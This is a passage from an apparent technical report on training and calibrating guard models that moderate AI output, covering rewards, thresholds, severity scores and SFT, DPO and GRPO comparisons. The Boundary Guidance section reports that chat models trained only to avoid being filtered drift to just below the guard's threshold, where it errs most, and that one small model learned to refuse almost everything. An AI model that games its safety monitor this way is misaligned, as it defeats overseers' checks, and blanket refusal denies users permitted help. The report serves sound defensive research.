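*F*_set is the F1 between the predicted and correct rules, and *F*_seq is a similar measure that also accounts for their order. If the agent broke rules 2 and 5, a guard receives a reward of 0.33 for listing only rule 2, 0.50 for listing rules 2, 5 and 7, and −0.5 for finding no violation. Unlike a single safe-or-unsafe reward, this reward is higher for wrong answers that are closer to the correct one.

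Feng and colleagues also control how much of the training signal goes to each part of the output. In standard GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a long explanation receives most of the signal. They give the explanation a third of the total weight and the verdict two thirds, regardless of the explanation's length.

Their guards started from Qwen3Guard. On their own test set, the 4B model was right 89.3% of the time about whether the agent had broken any rule, compared with 59.0% for the 4B Qwen3Guard and 67.3% for the 4B DynaGuard. On DynaBench, a test from DynaGuard's developers, it scored 71.8%, above Qwen3Guard's 51.6% but below the 4B DynaGuard's 74.2% and the 8B DynaGuard's 80.1%. Each team's guards did better on that team's own test, so part of what they learned is probably specific to the kinds of policy in their training data.

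## Scores, thresholds and calibration

GRPO usually rewards a guard for its verdict, but many operators also need a score so they can set their own thresholds. A message that a children's app should block may be acceptable on a forum for adults.

### Setting a threshold from two costs

Suppose that wrongly blocking a message costs a company £2 on average, and missing a violation costs it £18. If a message has probability *p* of being a violation, passing it costs £18*p* on average and blocking it costs £2(1 − *p*). Blocking is cheaper when

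$$18p > 2(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{2}{2+18} = 0.1$$

In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a message has a 30% chance of being a violation, passing it would cost this company £5.40 on average and blocking it would cost £1.40, so the company should block it. A platform that loses £6 from a false alarm and £2 from a miss has a threshold of 0.75, so it should pass the same message.

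Human review adds a third option. If a reviewer costs the first company £1 per message and always decides correctly, review is cheaper than passing when *p* is above 5.6% and cheaper than blocking when *p* is below 50%. The company should send every message with *p* between those two values to a reviewer.

Costs also affect which model to choose. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compares moderators by their average cost per item:

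$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of violations that get through, *π* is the share of content that breaks the policy, and *λ* is the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. The table uses Hu's error rates and sets *π* to 5%.

| Moderator | False positive rate | Miss rate | Cost if *λ* = 1 | Cost if *λ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
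| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Passing everything | 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

OLMo has a lower weighted error than Qwen when false positives and misses count equally, but Qwen's is lower when a miss counts ten times as much. With equal weights, passing everything would produce a lower error than using any of the nine general models in Hu's results. The false positive rates may be higher than in ordinary use because some of the harmless test items were designed to resemble harmful ones. Even so, an operator who has a score can raise the threshold to reduce false positives, which isn't possible with only the model's verdicts.

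### Why accuracy rewards push scores to the extremes

Rewarding a guard model only for correct verdicts does not train it to express uncertainty. The following comparison is this report's own derivation, not a published result.

Suppose 60% of annotators call a type of item unsafe, and each training example carries one annotator's label. The guard answers "unsafe" with probability *q* and earns 1 if its verdict matches the label. Its expected reward is

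$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This keeps rising with *q*, so the guard does best by always answering "unsafe". It then averages 0.60, compared with 0.52 if its verdicts matched the annotators' 60–40 split. DPO can also overshoot this split, as the earlier calculation showed.

Now suppose the guard instead states a probability *s* that the item is unsafe, and the reward subtracts the squared error, known as the Brier score:

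$$1 - 0.6(1-s)^2 - 0.4s^2$$

The guard's expected Brier reward is highest at *s* = 0.6, where it is 0.76, compared with 0.60 at a score of 100%. This works only if the developer keeps the individual votes. If the dataset records only the majority label, every such item is labelled "unsafe", and the Brier reward also pushes the score towards 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two rewards. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *c*, and earns

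$$R = \text{correct} - (c - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They prove that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right. On the 60–40 item, answering "unsafe" with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average. Answering "unsafe" with full confidence earns 0.20, and answering "safe" with 40% confidence earns 0.16. A logarithmic penalty could break this result because it has no limit, so a model might do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

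The researchers trained a 7B Qwen model on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. Adding the Brier term gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. On six other datasets, average ECE was 0.46 without the term and 0.21 with it, so some of the benefit carried over to new questions.

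These experiments covered question answering and mathematics, not moderation. A guard developer who tries the method should check how GRPO scales the rewards. Suppose two rollouts on the 60–40 item state 0.55 and 0.65. The reward for 0.65 is 0.08 higher than the reward for 0.55 if the label is "unsafe", and 0.12 lower if it is "safe". Over many labels, these differences cancel (0.6 × 0.08 = 0.4 × 0.12), and the guard stays near 0.6. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference in size, so the rollout with the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. The 0.65 rollout then gets +1 for 60% of labels and −1 for the other 40%, so training pushes the score above 0.6. Leaving out the division, as GSPR does, avoids the problem.

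*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares the Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The entropy-based reward gives the model a graded target for its uncertainty instead of a right-or-wrong label. A guard developer with several annotators per item could use the share of "unsafe" votes as a graded target.

### Recovering a score from a guard that reasons

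Liu and colleagues at Meta explain extreme scores differently: the guard's reasoning usually contains the conclusion before the guard gives its verdict. The verdict token's probability therefore reflects only one piece of reasoning, and a score for the content itself has to average over all the reasoning the guard might have written:

$$P(y \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(y \mid r, q)$$

Here *q* is the prompt, *r* is a reasoning trace and *y* is the verdict. No one can list every possible trace, so the researchers sample a few and average their scores. If six of ten traces give a 99% probability of a violation and four give 1%, the average is about 60%.

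On Task 2, averaging over traces sampled at temperature 1 raised R@P90 by 0.03 to 0.05 compared with a single trace at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. A single trace at temperature 1, which adds some randomness, already raised it by 0.03, so averaging contributed at most 0.02. There was no further gain after four traces, which take about four times as much computation as one.

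Averaging reveals doubt only if the traces sometimes reach different verdicts, and an accuracy reward trains the guard to reach the same one each time. In the 60–40 example, a fully trained guard would conclude "unsafe" in all ten traces, for an average of 99%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that generating new reasoning changed only 2.5% of a 3B guard's verdicts on text and 7.8% on images.

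Meta's other repair changes the output format. The guard gives a first decision, answers narrower questions such as whether the content contains a web link, and then gives a final decision. This change raised R@P90 from 0.05 to 0.59 in the earlier example, which came from Task 3.

Breaking up ties at the top of the scale can produce such a large jump. Suppose 200 items have scores of almost exactly 1, and 170 of them are violations. Precision is 85%, and no threshold can remove the 30 false alarms without also removing the violations. If a new format spreads those scores out, the operator may be able to reach 90% precision while still catching most violations. The researchers also call the new scores better calibrated because fewer lie at the extremes, but spreading scores out doesn't by itself make them match observed frequencies.

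### How well calibrated guards are

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and the original Llama Guard had the highest, at 28.5%. MD-Judge, a guard that checks only responses, had the lowest average ECE on responses, at 11.4%. On one prompt set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, but were wrong more often than that confidence implied.

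Miscalibration can be underconfidence as well as overconfidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures are right, most of the calibration error came from correct verdicts with too little confidence.

The researchers also found that the user's prompt affected verdicts on responses. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16.4% after unsafe ones. The two earlier versions of Llama Guard showed the same pattern. Such a score partly reflects how dangerous the prompt was, so an operator who uses it to judge responses may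 block harmless answers to dangerous prompts.

Operators can adjust scores without retraining the guard. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a violation by a number *T*:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

With *T* = 3, a score of 99% becomes 82%. The operator chooses the *T* that best fits a set of labelled items. Liu, Huang and colleagues chose *T* using XSTest and applied it to their other datasets, with little success. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

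They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It measures the guard's bias towards either verdict on a blank input, then corrects for it. Average ECE on prompts fell slightly for five of the six guards tested, but WildGuard's rose to 24.1%.

Temperature scaling worked much better in Hu's 2026 tests, which covered six general models and four guards on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks. Hu fitted one temperature per general model on half the items and tested it on the other half, which cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The models differ from those in the 2024 study, but a likely reason for the better result is that both halves came from the same datasets. An operator therefore probably needs labelled examples of its own content to fit the temperature.

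Temperature scaling can change a model's decisions at a fixed threshold based on costs. With *T* = 3, a score of 2% becomes 21%, so the company with a threshold of 0.1 would block an item that it used to pass. Hu reports that temperature scaling doesn't change decisions, which is true at a threshold of 0.5 because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign.

The share of violations matters too. Half of Hu's test items are harmful. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on such a set and gives an item a score of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of a platform's content breaks its policy, and the guard's scores for harmful and harmless items are distributed as in the test, the odds become

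$$4 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} = 0.21$$

The true probability is then about 17%. An operator that ignored this would block far too much.

A well-calibrated model can still be a poor moderator. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, at 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful content. Its confidence was a poor guide to which items needed human review. When reviewers took the half it was least sure about, OLMo still misclassified 24.7% of the rest. For Gemma-2-9B, the same review cut the error rate on the remaining items from 17.3% to 8.4%.

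The dedicated guards were better calibrated on average than the general models, with an expected calibration error of about 0.13 against 0.205 on benchmarks with no known overlap with their training data. They also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains some of its misses.

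Other recent work suggests that a guard's training method affects its calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a text fits the safe and unsafe classes. Qwen3Guard ranked content well in the same tests but made more high-confidence errors (over 90%) than LLaDA-Guard. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to be robust to changes that preserve a text's meaning cut ECE by 35–40% for Llama Guard models on one benchmark. Llama Guard 3 8B still had an ECE of about 0.23 after this training, too high for an operator to treat its scores as probabilities.

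### Scores for severity

The probability that content violates a policy depends on the policy. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a guard to score severity from 0 to 100, so that platforms with different policies could apply different thresholds to the same score. A score of 40 doesn't mean a 40% chance of a violation, so an operator can't apply the cost formula to it directly.

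A language model scored the training items using written rubrics, and the researchers then adjusted the scores to fit the original labels. They rescaled scores to between 0 and 40 for items labelled safe, and to between 30 and 100 for items labelled unsafe. For example, a score of 50 becomes 20 if the item is labelled safe and 65 if it is labelled unsafe.

They trained the guard with SFT and then GRPO. The GRPO reward includes 1 point for the right category, or −1 for a wrong one, plus

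$$R_{\text{score}} = 2 - \frac{4\,|\hat r - r|}{\max(r,\,100-r)}$$

where *r* is the target score and *r̂* is the guard's. If the target is 70, a score of 60 earns 1.43 and a score of 0 earns −2. Unlike the Brier reward, this one uses the absolute error, so it wouldn't by itself produce moderate scores. If the targets were only 0 and 100, in a 40–60 split, the best score would be 100. FlexGuard learns intermediate scores because its targets are graded.

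The researchers built FlexBench to test the guard. It has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses in five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The strict policy allows only benign content, the moderate policy also allows low-risk content, and the loose policy allows moderate-risk content as well. For FlexGuard, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the researchers used a small validation set to choose a separate threshold for each policy. They gave GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, written rules for each policy.

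The table shows F1 in percent. The last row is calculated from the share of violations under each policy.

| Model | Prompts: strict / moderate / loose | Responses: strict / moderate / loose |
|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | 84.0 / 83.1 / 78.3 | 75.8 / 82.7 / 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0 / 75.2 / 67.1 | 69.2 / 81.2 / 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 / 77.6 / 71.3 | 74.1 / 81.3 / 76.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.8 / 74.4 / 59.2 | 66.7 / 54.5 / 74.6 |
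| Flagging everything | 66.7 / 54.5 / 40.0 | 66.7 / 54.5 / 40.0 |

FlexGuard scored highest under every policy, though it barely beat Qwen3Guard on prompts under the strict one. Ding and colleagues interpret the swings in the other models' scores as a failure to adapt to different levels of strictness, but part of the change arises because F1 depends on the share of items that are violations, which is half under the strict policy and a quarter under the loose one. If a guard caught 83% of violations and wrongly flagged 17% of acceptable items under both policies, its F1 would fall from 83% to 71%, which is most of Qwen3Guard's drop on prompts.

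WildGuard's results on responses under the strict and moderate policies match those of a guard that flags everything. The threshold search probably produced a threshold that flags every response, so those two figures are little evidence of how well WildGuard's scores rank responses.

The way the benchmark was labeled may also have favored FlexGuard. A language model drafted the labels and human annotators corrected them. The model's reported agreement with the annotators was 69.9% on prompts and 63.2% on responses. The same figures are reported for Doubao-1.6-Pro, the model that scored FlexGuard's training data. If one model did both jobs, FlexGuard could have learned some of the labeling biases that remained in the benchmark after correction.

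Most of the improvement came from the graded training data. Average F1 on prompts was 64.3% after SFT on safe and unsafe labels, 77.9% after SFT on the adjusted severity scores, and 81.8% after GRPO. When GRPO rewarded only the category, average F1 was 69.7%, so the score reward mattered.

An operator without validation data can use default thresholds of 20, 40 and 60. These gave an average F1 of 80.3% on prompts, 1.5 points below the fitted thresholds. The rescaling may explain part of the gap. An item with a raw score of 30 belongs to the low-risk tier, but if its original label is "unsafe", the rescaling sets its target to 51. The default moderate threshold of 40 would flag it, even though the moderate policy allows low-risk content.

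### Training a chat model to avoid the threshold

A developer can also change the content the guard sees. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) proposes Boundary Guidance, which trains a chat model to write responses that a guard can classify with confidence. Ball and Haupt argue that training a chat model only to avoid being filtered pushes its responses just below the threshold, where the guard makes the most mistakes.

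For the company with costs of £2 and £18, borderline responses are the most expensive. At its threshold of 10%, passing and blocking both cost £1.80 on average. At 1%, passing costs £0.18, and at 90%, blocking costs £0.20. Ball and Haupt prove more generally that a system does worst at its threshold if the threshold is set where blocking and passing are equally useful and, as the score rises, blocking never becomes less useful and passing never becomes more useful.

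Their reward for a response is

$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

where *u* is a reward model's score for helpfulness and *t* is the probability of harm according to the guard, Llama Guard 2. The second term gives the same reward to a clearly dangerous response as to a clearly safe one, because the filter will block the dangerous one. The researchers trained four chat models with GRPO on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4.1 then judged the output of the whole system. A blocked response received the best possible score for harmlessness and the worst for helpfulness.

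| Chat model | Harmfulness before training | After, with *u* (change in helpfulness) | After, without *u* (change in helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 (+0.13) | 0.01 (−0.73) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 (+0.03) | 0.03 (+0.03) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 (+0.03) | 0.01 (+0.04) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 (−0.05) | 0.05 (+0.04) |

Harmfulness fell for all four models. With the full reward, only one model became less helpful, and the drop was not statistically significant. Without the helpfulness score, the three larger models did about as well, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything, which keeps it far from the threshold and makes it useless. The main comparison is with untrained models, so it doesn't show whether avoiding the threshold works better than training a model to be filtered less often.

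Ball and Haupt also tried rewarding more harmful responses to unsafe prompts, so that the filter could catch them more easily. This made three of the four systems more harmful, because the chat models refused less often and the filter missed some harmful responses. Using a weaker guard, ShieldGemma 2B instead of Llama Guard 2, with no helpfulness score, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10.

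The method relies on the guard being right when its score is extreme. Before training, 87% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses to jailbreaks already had scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, and training raised this to 97%. But Llama Guard 2 had an average ECE of 23.2% on responses in the 2024 study, so an extreme score is weak evidence that its classification is correct. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training could increase the kinds of harmful response that the guard confidently classifies as safe. A developer could check for this by having people label a sample of the lowest-scoring responses from before and after training.

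## Whether ordinary label training does as well

Training on labels is the simplest way to build a guard. Cross-entropy penalises wrong verdicts directly and needs no rejected outputs, rollouts or reward design. With a classification head, even a small model can return a score in a single pass. If a classifier like this matches a guard that reasons, the more complicated training needs some other justification.

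### LeanGuard

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested this with GuardReasoner's training data, 127,465 items with both labels and written reasoning. Na trained ModernBERT-large, a 395-million-parameter encoder, on the labels alone. The resulting guard, LeanGuard, has one head for each of GuardReasoner's three questions. It averaged an F1 of 82.90 on 13 public test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.26 over three training runs. The released GuardReasoner models scored 82.05 with 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion.

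LeanGuard and GuardReasoner share a training corpus but differ in architecture, size, pretraining and loss, so Na claims only that a small classifier is sufficient. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Na trained two versions of the same base model on the same items, with the same optimiser and schedule. One version wrote the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other wrote only the verdict.

| Base model | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
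|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base, 220 million parameters | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | Not applicable | 82.90 |

The Llama row is the main controlled result, and it shows no benefit from reasoning. Na gives less weight to the T5 row because T5's seven-point loss may come from early reasoning mistakes that cause errors in the rest of the output.

Neither row tests preference training, because both versions of each model used ordinary SFT. The closest thing to a test of DPO is another run that left out GuardReasoner's preference stage. It scored 81.93, almost the same as the released 1B model. Na doesn't make clear whether that run included reasoning.

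The result also conflicts with GuardReasoner's ablation, in which reasoning raised the 1B model's F1 by 6.3 points over training on labels alone. GuardReasoner's label-only baseline therefore scored about 74.7, while Na's label-only model of the same size scored 81.42. The gap probably comes from how the two teams trained their baselines, and a weak baseline can make any added training stage look valuable.

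Na concludes that reasoning didn't help because the model reaches a verdict first and then justifies it. Sampling the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed only 5.08% of verdicts. Na also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning and applied it to earlier points. The classifier's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end. An unchanged average could hide individual changes that cancel out, but the low rate of changed verdicts also supports Na's explanation.

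Na estimates that LeanGuard uses about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's inference compute. That estimate counts a full pass over the input for every token of reasoning, but deployed models usually store their calculations for the input and reuse them. With this reuse, a guard with three times LeanGuard's parameters would do about four times as much arithmetic for 300 tokens of input and 100 of reasoning. The delay is harder to reduce because the guard has to generate the 100 tokens one after another.

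The encoder's scores were also more useful at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1. Averaging its scores over several reasoning traces, as Liu and colleagues did at Meta, might narrow the gap.

LeanGuard still performed well when some of its training labels were wrong. Its F1 fell from 83.04 to 82.16 when Na flipped 10% of the labels at random, and to 80.56 when Na flipped 30%. Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the same corrupted labels, so this doesn't show that the encoder is more robust than a reasoning guard. Real labelling errors tend to cluster on borderline items, where they may do more damage than random errors.

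LeanGuard's main limitation is that it reads the prompt and response but not the policy, so an operator who changes a rule has to relabel data and retrain. Na points out that a quarter of the corpus was enough for an F1 of 81.43, but a quarter is still about 32,000 items. At the pace of Meta's expert reviewers, labelling that many would take more than a year.

Label training can also produce guards that read a policy, as Llama Guard showed. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a more recent example, Roblox Guard 1.0. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on more than 384,000 instructions with varying taxonomies.

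### Evidence from other classification tasks

Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025), in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, tested DPO on bare labels. They sorted 4,933 Indian social media posts into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, with a single digit as the output. After SFT on 3,156 posts, Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 of 69.52 over the three classes. They then ran DPO on another 790 posts, using the correct digit as the chosen output and the model's most likely wrong digit as the rejected one. The average F1 fell to 68.40.

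With only 987 test posts, a drop of 1.1 points could be due to chance. But DPO brought no gain even with new labelled posts to learn from, which fits the earlier analysis of one-token verdicts. Mahajan and Rangaswamy also found that SFT on labels alone beat SFT on labels with justifications, although justifications had helped the untrained models.

GRPO was also less accurate than SFT on several ordinary classification tasks. *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on film reviews, requests to voice assistants, emotions in tweets and news topics, with training sets of 1,225 to 16,000 items. SFT was more accurate on all four tasks for both Qwen models trained, by 1.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

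Zeng and colleagues' own method combines SFT and GRPO. The model writes a first guess, trained with cross-entropy, then reasons and gives a final answer, trained with GRPO. This beat SFT by 0.2 to 1.1 points with the Qwen models, so reinforcement learning added a little once the model was also learning directly from labels. Their GRPO baseline may understate how well GRPO can do, because they used 16 rollouts per item and Meta's moderation results improved greatly with more.

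The most favourable evidence for DPO comes from medicine. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT and then with DPO on the same items. In one task, the models identified descriptions of urinary tract infections, which required both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. In two others, they decided whether a patient's message was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer it.

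| Task | Llama 3: before / SFT / DPO | Mistral: before / SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection, F1 | 0.63 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Who should answer, F1 | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.52 / 0.66 |
| Urgency, F1 | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.85 |
| Medical exam questions, accuracy | 7% / 28% / 36% | 22% / 33% / 40% |
| Summaries, score out of 5 | 4.11 / 4.21 / 4.34 | 3.93 / 3.98 / 4.08 |

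The 0.52 for Mistral comes from the abstract, but the results section gives 0.58. DPO's gain is significant with either figure. Savage and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough for classification with clear criteria, while DPO helps with abstract criteria. They suggest that SFT strengthens word associations and that contrasting examples teach a deeper understanding, but they didn't test this explanation.

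The two message tasks are the most relevant to guards, because guards also classify content. Many moderation rules resemble "does this need a physician?" more than a two-part test for an infection. But each message task has only two possible labels, so the rejected label added no information, and the improvement must have come from the way DPO trained the model.

SFT may not have worked properly. It raised Llama's F1 on who should answer by only 0.03, and a better SFT run might have closed much of the gap. DPO also had more chances to find a good setting, because the researchers varied *β* as well as the learning rate. They chose the number of steps by watching when the validation error levelled off, which makes it less likely that they stopped SFT too early. However, they did not continue SFT from the same starting point as DPO. One physician labelled all the messages, including the 200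 in the test set.

DPO also took longer. On the infection task, 1,000 training steps took about 50 minutes with DPO and 20 with SFT.

### What practitioners advise

Developers' guidance mostly favours labels for classification, although it is based more on experience than on controlled tests. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness, but not for completely new tasks or tasks without clear human preferences. It recommends SFT for producing a specific format and correcting failures to follow instructions. It recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for complex specialist tasks with measurable feedback, including those with few labels, but not for tasks where the model has no initial skill. It also recommends using SFT before DPO.

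By these criteria, SFT suits a guard with a fixed policy and plenty of labels. A guard that has to reason through a long policy with few expert labels is a better candidate for reinforcement learning.

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe small chat models from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. They report that DPO helps most on tasks whose criteria are "discriminative rather than enumerable", meaning tasks such as writing, where people can tell which of two answers is better but can't list all the right ones. This doesn't support using DPO on classifiers, though they are also called discriminative models, because a guard's possible verdicts are easy to list.

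Their figures are consistent with the advice. On an in-house test of more than 300 prompts, scored out of 3, DPO raised the average writing score from 2.469 to 2.593 and lowered the average score on knowledge questions from 2.218 to 2.123. These are small changes on a small test of chat responses.

### Whether the benchmarks are too easy

Na acknowledges that the public benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help much. Many items are short and obviously harmful or harmless, and a classifier needs only 512 tokens of context to match GuardReasoner-1B. Na expects reasoning to help more when a policy has several steps, when rules combine, or when the guard model has to look something up.

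Guards perform much worse in some domains than in others. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 items in eight domains, including finance, law, education and computer code. They drew more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents and used language models to write items that broke each rule and safe items on the same topic. WildGuard had an F1 of 86.5 on finance but 55.0 on code. Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on rules from the EU AI Act.

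About half the items are violations, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 66.7. None of the 19 guards reached that score on code. The best scored 64.0. It caught only 51% of violations, although about 86% of its flags were correct. Part of the problem was therefore an overly strict threshold for flagging, rather than an inability to recognise violations.

Kang and colleagues also report that larger guards aren't always better, since the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 0.485, compared with 0.423 for the 8B version. But the 1B guard's recall and F1 were close to 50% in every domain, as coin flips would produce. The comparison shows that the larger guard missed many violations, but it is poor evidence that the smaller one learned anything useful about these policies.

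These results support the objection that strong scores on common benchmarks don't carry over to every domain. They don't show that reasoning or preference training would fix this, because Kang and colleagues compared already trained guard models that differed in training data and base model, and none was a GuardReasoner model.

ExpGuard suggests that better labelled data can fix at least part of the problem. Choi and colleagues trained this 7B guard to predict only "safe" or "unsafe". In one prompt they want it to catch, a user asks how to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so hiding it could mislead investors, but a guard that hasn't learned the term may label the prompt safe.

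On prompts from finance, medicine and law, ExpGuard had an F1 of 93.3, compared with 84.4 for WildGuard. Without the specialist training data, ExpGuard's F1 fell to 85.3. Adding this labelled data therefore raised F1 by eight points, several times the overall gain from DPO in the GuardReasoner and DT-Guard ablations.

The test favors ExpGuard somewhat, because the same process generated its training and test prompts. The same three language models also supplied the initial labels for both, and experts checked only the financial part of the test. The specialist data mattered much less for responses. Removing it lowered ExpGuard's response F1 only from 92.7 to 92.0, so most of its 15-point lead over WildGuard on responses must come from something else.

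More labels also helped against specialist jailbreaks. After Choi and colleagues added 270 labelled examples of these jailbreaks to the training data, the retrained guard beat all the others in that test. But they did not train a version with reasoning, DPO or GRPO on the same items. ExpGuard therefore shows that ordinary label training can handle hard domains, but it does not show that label training works better than those methods.

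### A fair comparison

An experiment that could decide between the methods would start with one base model and one set of expert-labelled items, each paired with a written policy. After a shared round of SFT, the researchers would train four versions of the model. Three would follow the earlier design for isolating DPO's effect: more SFT on random items, SFT on hard items, and DPO on the same hard items. The fourth would use GRPO on those hard items, with a reward for the correct label.

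Studies leave out SFT on the hard items more often than any other comparison. Yang and colleagues, for example, ran reinforcement learning on the examples their guard model consistently got wrong, and also joined related prompts and speech transcripts into harder examples. Without a comparison to SFT on the same examples, it is unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) shows how much new data can matter. Heavy SFT made the guard model flag too many harmless inputs, so the developers added GRPO. When the harmless items for GRPO resembled those from SFT, the guard received almost perfect rewards in training but got worse at recognising harmless test items. The developers then required GRPO to use harmless datasets that SFT hadn't used, but an SFT run could have used those datasets too.

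Each of the four versions should have one variant with reasoning and one with labels alone, to keep Na's question separate from the choice of loss. For DPO, the chosen outputs should come from the model itself, because Li and colleagues at Bilibili found that human-written refusals made their chat model refuse too much, while refusals the model generated didn't.

Equal compute should mean equal processor time, including the time spent generating rollouts. At the speeds Savage and colleagues measured for the infection task, ten hours would allow 30,000 steps of SFT or 12,000 of DPO. Every method should also get the same number of trial settings, and training may stop early if validation results get worse.

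The test should use policies absent from training, including some that reverse an item's usual label. The researchers would set each guard's threshold to give the same false positive rate, such as 1%, and compare recall. This needs a large test set. With 1,000 harmless items, a 1% rate means only ten false alarms, and chance could easily make it six or fourteen. With 1,000 violations and 80% recall, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, as large as most of the reported gains from DPO. Each method would also need several training runs, since Na's F1 had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 between runs.

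A small encoder that doesn't take the policy as input could serve as a further baseline. The researchers would retrain it with increasing numbers of labels for each new policy and record how many it needs to match the best of the other guards. An operator could use that number to judge when labelling is cheaper than a more complicated guard.

Several studies have run parts of this experiment.

| Study | What it compares | What is missing |
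|---|---|---|
| Na | SFT with and without reasoning, on the same moderation items | DPO, GRPO and new policies |
| Mahajan and Rangaswamy | SFT, then DPO on further labelled posts | SFT on those further posts, and new policies |
| Zeng and colleagues | SFT, GRPO and a hybrid on the same items | DPO and moderation policies |
| Savage and colleagues | SFT, then DPO on the same items | Continued SFT and moderation policies |
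| Liu and colleagues at Meta | SFT and GRPO on real moderation tasks | The same training items for both, and DPO |
| *AdaGuard*, the study of AI agents | SFT, then reinforcement learning on policies of up to 100 rules | SFT on hard items, and DPO |

Kazemi Rad and colleagues' study is still the closest one on the preference losses. GSPR is the closest on new policies. It compared SFT with SFT followed by GRPO on taxonomies that the guard hadn't seen. But its developers didn't train a DPO version or run SFT on the GRPO items, and they reported accuracy instead of recall at a matched false positive rate.
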